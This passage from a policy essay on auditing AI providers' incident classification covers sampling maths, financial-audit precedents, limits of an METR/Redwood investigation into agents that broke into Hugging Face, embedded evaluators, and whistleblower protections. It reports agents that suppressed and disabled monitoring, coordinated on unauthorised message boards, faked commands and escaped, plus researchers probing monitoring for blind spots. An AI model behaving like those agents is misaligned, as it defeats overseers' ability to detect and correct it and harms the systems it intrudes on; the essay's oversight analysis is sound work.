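If the provider has misclassified a fraction *f* of the entries, a randomly chosen entry is correct with probability 1 − *f*. All *k* entries in a random sample are correct with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the auditor finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

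| Share of entries misclassified | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry, the auditor needs a sample of about 3 divided by the error rate. The table assumes a long log. If the log has only 400 entries and four are wrong, a sample of 211 is enough, rather than about 300.

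A log can contain errors even if the auditor's sample has none. If the auditor checks 59 entries and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. But in a log of 2,000 entries, a rate just below 5% would still mean nearly 100 findings that customers should have heard about. An honest provider can also fail an audit by chance. Under paragraph 15, a provider that misclassifies only 1% of its entries has about an 8% chance of exceeding the 2% limit in a sample of 299 and having to pay.

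The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error it looks at. A log entry may leave out the detail that made the finding serious, and a reviewer may share the engineers' habit of treating some faults as normal. If the auditor spots only 70% of errors, it needs to review 85 entries, not 59, to have a 95% chance of catching a 5% error rate.

An auditor can improve on a random sample of the whole log by sampling where errors matter most. Suppose the log has 2,000 entries, 100 of which concern access controls, and the provider has wrongly classed ten of those 100 as minor. A random sample of 59 entries from the whole log has about a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten, while a random sample of only 29 access-control entries has a 97% chance. Because the provider chooses the headings, the auditor should also sample the rest of the log in case an access-control failure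 has been filed under "software bug".

### Findings that nobody logged

An auditor who samples a provider's log cannot detect findings that were never logged. If the provider logged only half its findings but classified those correctly, the auditor would measure an error rate of zero.

Some events are missing from the log because nobody looked for them, as with the break-ins that Anthropic discovered months later. In other cases, the model itself may interfere with monitoring. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

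An auditor can test for gaps in the provider's log by staging events. If it stages 50 unauthorised file copies in the provider's test systems and the log records 40, the system captures about 80% of such events, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from 66% to 90%. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did a broader version of this at OpenAI, spending three weeks trying to defeat the company's internal monitoring of its agents. METR reported in October 2026 that the pair had found a number of new vulnerabilities. One of its staff had found several at Anthropic in March. Both companies deserve credit for letting outsiders look for blind spots.

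The other way to find gaps is to compare the provider's log with a second record, as the inspector general did with hospital charts. Customers' own fault records can serve as the second record here. Suppose the provider's log contains 200 permission faults from the past year, customers separately recorded 50, and 30 of those 50 are also in the provider's log. The provider caught 60% of the faults that customers saw. If it caught the same share of all faults, there were about 333 in total, and about 133 are missing from its log. Both estimates are probably too low, because obvious faults tend to appear in both records and subtle ones in neither.

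### The auditor who sets its own threshold

Financial auditing has the longest record of outsiders checking what managers consider immaterial. An American auditor sets its own materiality figure when it plans the audit instead of adopting management's. It often starts from about 5% of pre-tax profit, and uses a lower figure for individual accounts so that small errors do not add up unnoticed. It lists every error it finds, apart from clearly trivial ones, and asks management to correct them. It must then show the errors that management declined to correct to the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors. The committee therefore sees what the managers dismissed, as a customer's auditor would under paragraph 12.

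Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of larger listed companies have also had to give their own opinion on the company's internal controls, the procedures that should prevent or catch errors. The auditor must report a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, even if no such error has occurred. An AI auditor could likewise report a weakness if a provider lets its engineers close a failed test without recording it, even if no serious finding has been missed yet.

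The system's best-known flaw is that companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. The 2002 act banned most consulting for audit clients, made the company's audit committee responsible for choosing the auditor and created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the company still pays. The board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

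There is some evidence that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories whose auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with other inspectors rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. An auditor paid by customers would instead be tempted to find enough errors to justify next year's audit.

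No agreed rules define what counts as a finding in an AI audit, so two competent auditors could report different numbers of findings from the same records. Financial auditors have a common measure because accounting rules define profit, and they can express an error as a share of it. A contract can partly solve the problem for AI audits by giving the auditor a list of triggers to apply.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

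The terms of an investigation can leave a company's classification unexamined even if the investigators are competent and independent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms on which they studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. OpenAI gave them two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They agreed on seven questions.

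| Within scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|
| Events from 26 June to 13 July | Agents' unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Which models took part, and what instructions they had | Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern |
| What the agents did and how they reasoned | How training produced the behaviour |
| Whether the agents hid their actions or worked together | How well the safeguards worked, and how far the security breach went |
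| Whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour | How well OpenAI investigated, and its planned repairs |

None of the seven questions covers when OpenAI's staff first saw a warning sign, how they classified it or who decided it could wait. The investigation therefore could not test how well the company judged what was important. Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. Those failures are now the subject of a lawsuit, in which the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. An audit right should let the auditor go back to the first recorded sign of a problem, however long before the incident it appeared.

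OpenAI also had influence because it chose the evidence. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the agents' message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, of which the first set had included only about a fifth. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report as a result. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead, but an auditor with one visit would have had only that set.

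The team then ran a check that an auditor could copy. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity, but that the data contained a little over 90% of it because some pieces were missing.

The investigators could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that agents had faked. There were so many transcripts that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and a small share of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. An auditor in that position could use another developer's model and check a random sample of its work by hand.

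OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed at the start that the team could describe the scope and terms. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Paragraph 14 of the sample clause applies the same idea to refused requests.

METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It still depended on developers to invite it in. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge in a footnote that knowing their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A provider with a binding duty to admit an auditor could not respond to a frank report by refusing further access.

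### Audit laws and the White House accord

Of the three states with incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, only Illinois will require audits, yearly from 2028. No audit has taken place, and developers could still influence how auditors interpret the requirement. Even a strict auditor would have to apply the act's threshold for reporting, which has the same four limbs as California's. An auditor who read the payroll provider's log and found the stray copies would have to agree that the provider owed the state no report.

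California's legislature dropped audits when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. In February 2026 SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Two other California bills addressed parts of the problem in 2025. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that met their safety standards, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A certifier could have refused a developer with a poor system for classifying incidents, but the protection might also have drawn developers to the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report their misconduct, but it gave customers no right to an audit. The legislature's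 session ended on 31 August 2026, and bills not passed by then generally lapsed, so a deployer should check the status of both.

The White House accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An auditor checks a company's records and procedures against a standard, while an evaluator typically tests how a model behaves. A company could therefore satisfy this provision by hiring an evaluator who never sees how it classifies incidents. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for choosing a weak auditor or none.

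### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Such access could reveal problems that tests of finished models miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

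Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The arrangement resembles the consulting ties that the 2002 act banned for auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding and access, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

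OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff and may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
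| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and bars publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

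Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. It may publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Apollo's team of six will stay four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Both sets of terms let readers learn about some of the gaps in the evidence, which is more than most customers' contracts offer.

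Critics mostly object that OpenAI keeps control of access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, which would probably be the best record of how staff first described an incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House accord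 commitments and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

The programme could still reveal misclassified incidents. One of the claims Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a single ignored case would disprove it. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But under the announced plans, none of the four will check whether OpenAI was right to treat particular findings as too minor to disclose, and none can order it to notify a customer.

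Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around claims that an evaluator can verify or disprove. A deployer could ask its provider to add a claim such as "we have notified customers of every access-control failure since 1 January", and ask the evaluator to test it with a random sample. This would cost far less than a separate audit for each customer, but an evaluator whose access depends on the provider's goodwill might be reluctant to add the claim.

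One assessor can also cover several providers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. An assessor with that access could see whether one provider calls a fault minor when another treats it as serious. METR refuses payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can do so because donors fund it, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, but a commercial auditor would need another source of income.

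### Employees who disagree with the classification

Employees can reveal a finding that nobody logged, and SB 53 protects some of them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, written before the governor signed the act, explains that the protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that the developer's activities create a specific, substantial risk of catastrophe, the developer may not stop them from reporting it or retaliate afterwards. They can sue if it does, and the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of their reports. Because a reasonable belief is enough, an employee can raise a case that the company has decided not to report.

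Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Engineers on product teams may not qualify, nor may contractors, such as those at the test-building firm Irregular. Older California law protects all employees who report any violation of law, which would include a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident.

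Neither law would help an engineer who thought the payroll bureau should know about the stray copies. The copies pose no catastrophic risk, and a provider does not violate a statute merely by breaching its contract. Both laws also protect reports to authorities or to people inside the company, but not reports to a customer. If she told the bureau, the provider could probably dismiss her for breaching confidentiality.

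Fear of dismissal can also weaken an audit that depends on interviews. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and staff may stay quiet whichever account is true. Under the November pilot, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI would therefore learn which engineer had contacted Apollo before she could explain her concern.

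A customer can add one more paragraph to the audit right:

16. *Staff.* Provider must not discipline, dismiss or sue anyone for giving the Auditor accurate information about a Finding, and must tell its staff and contractors how to reach the Auditor in confidence.

The paragraph protects staff only when they give the auditor information about findings, and the auditor owes the provider confidentiality, which should ease any concern the provider has about trade secrets. The engineer could not enforce the paragraph under many contracts because she is not a party to them, so the drafter should expressly give staff that right. Once she has told the auditor which test to look at, the auditor can request the transcript of that test as part of its ordinary sample, without revealing that anyone pointed to it.
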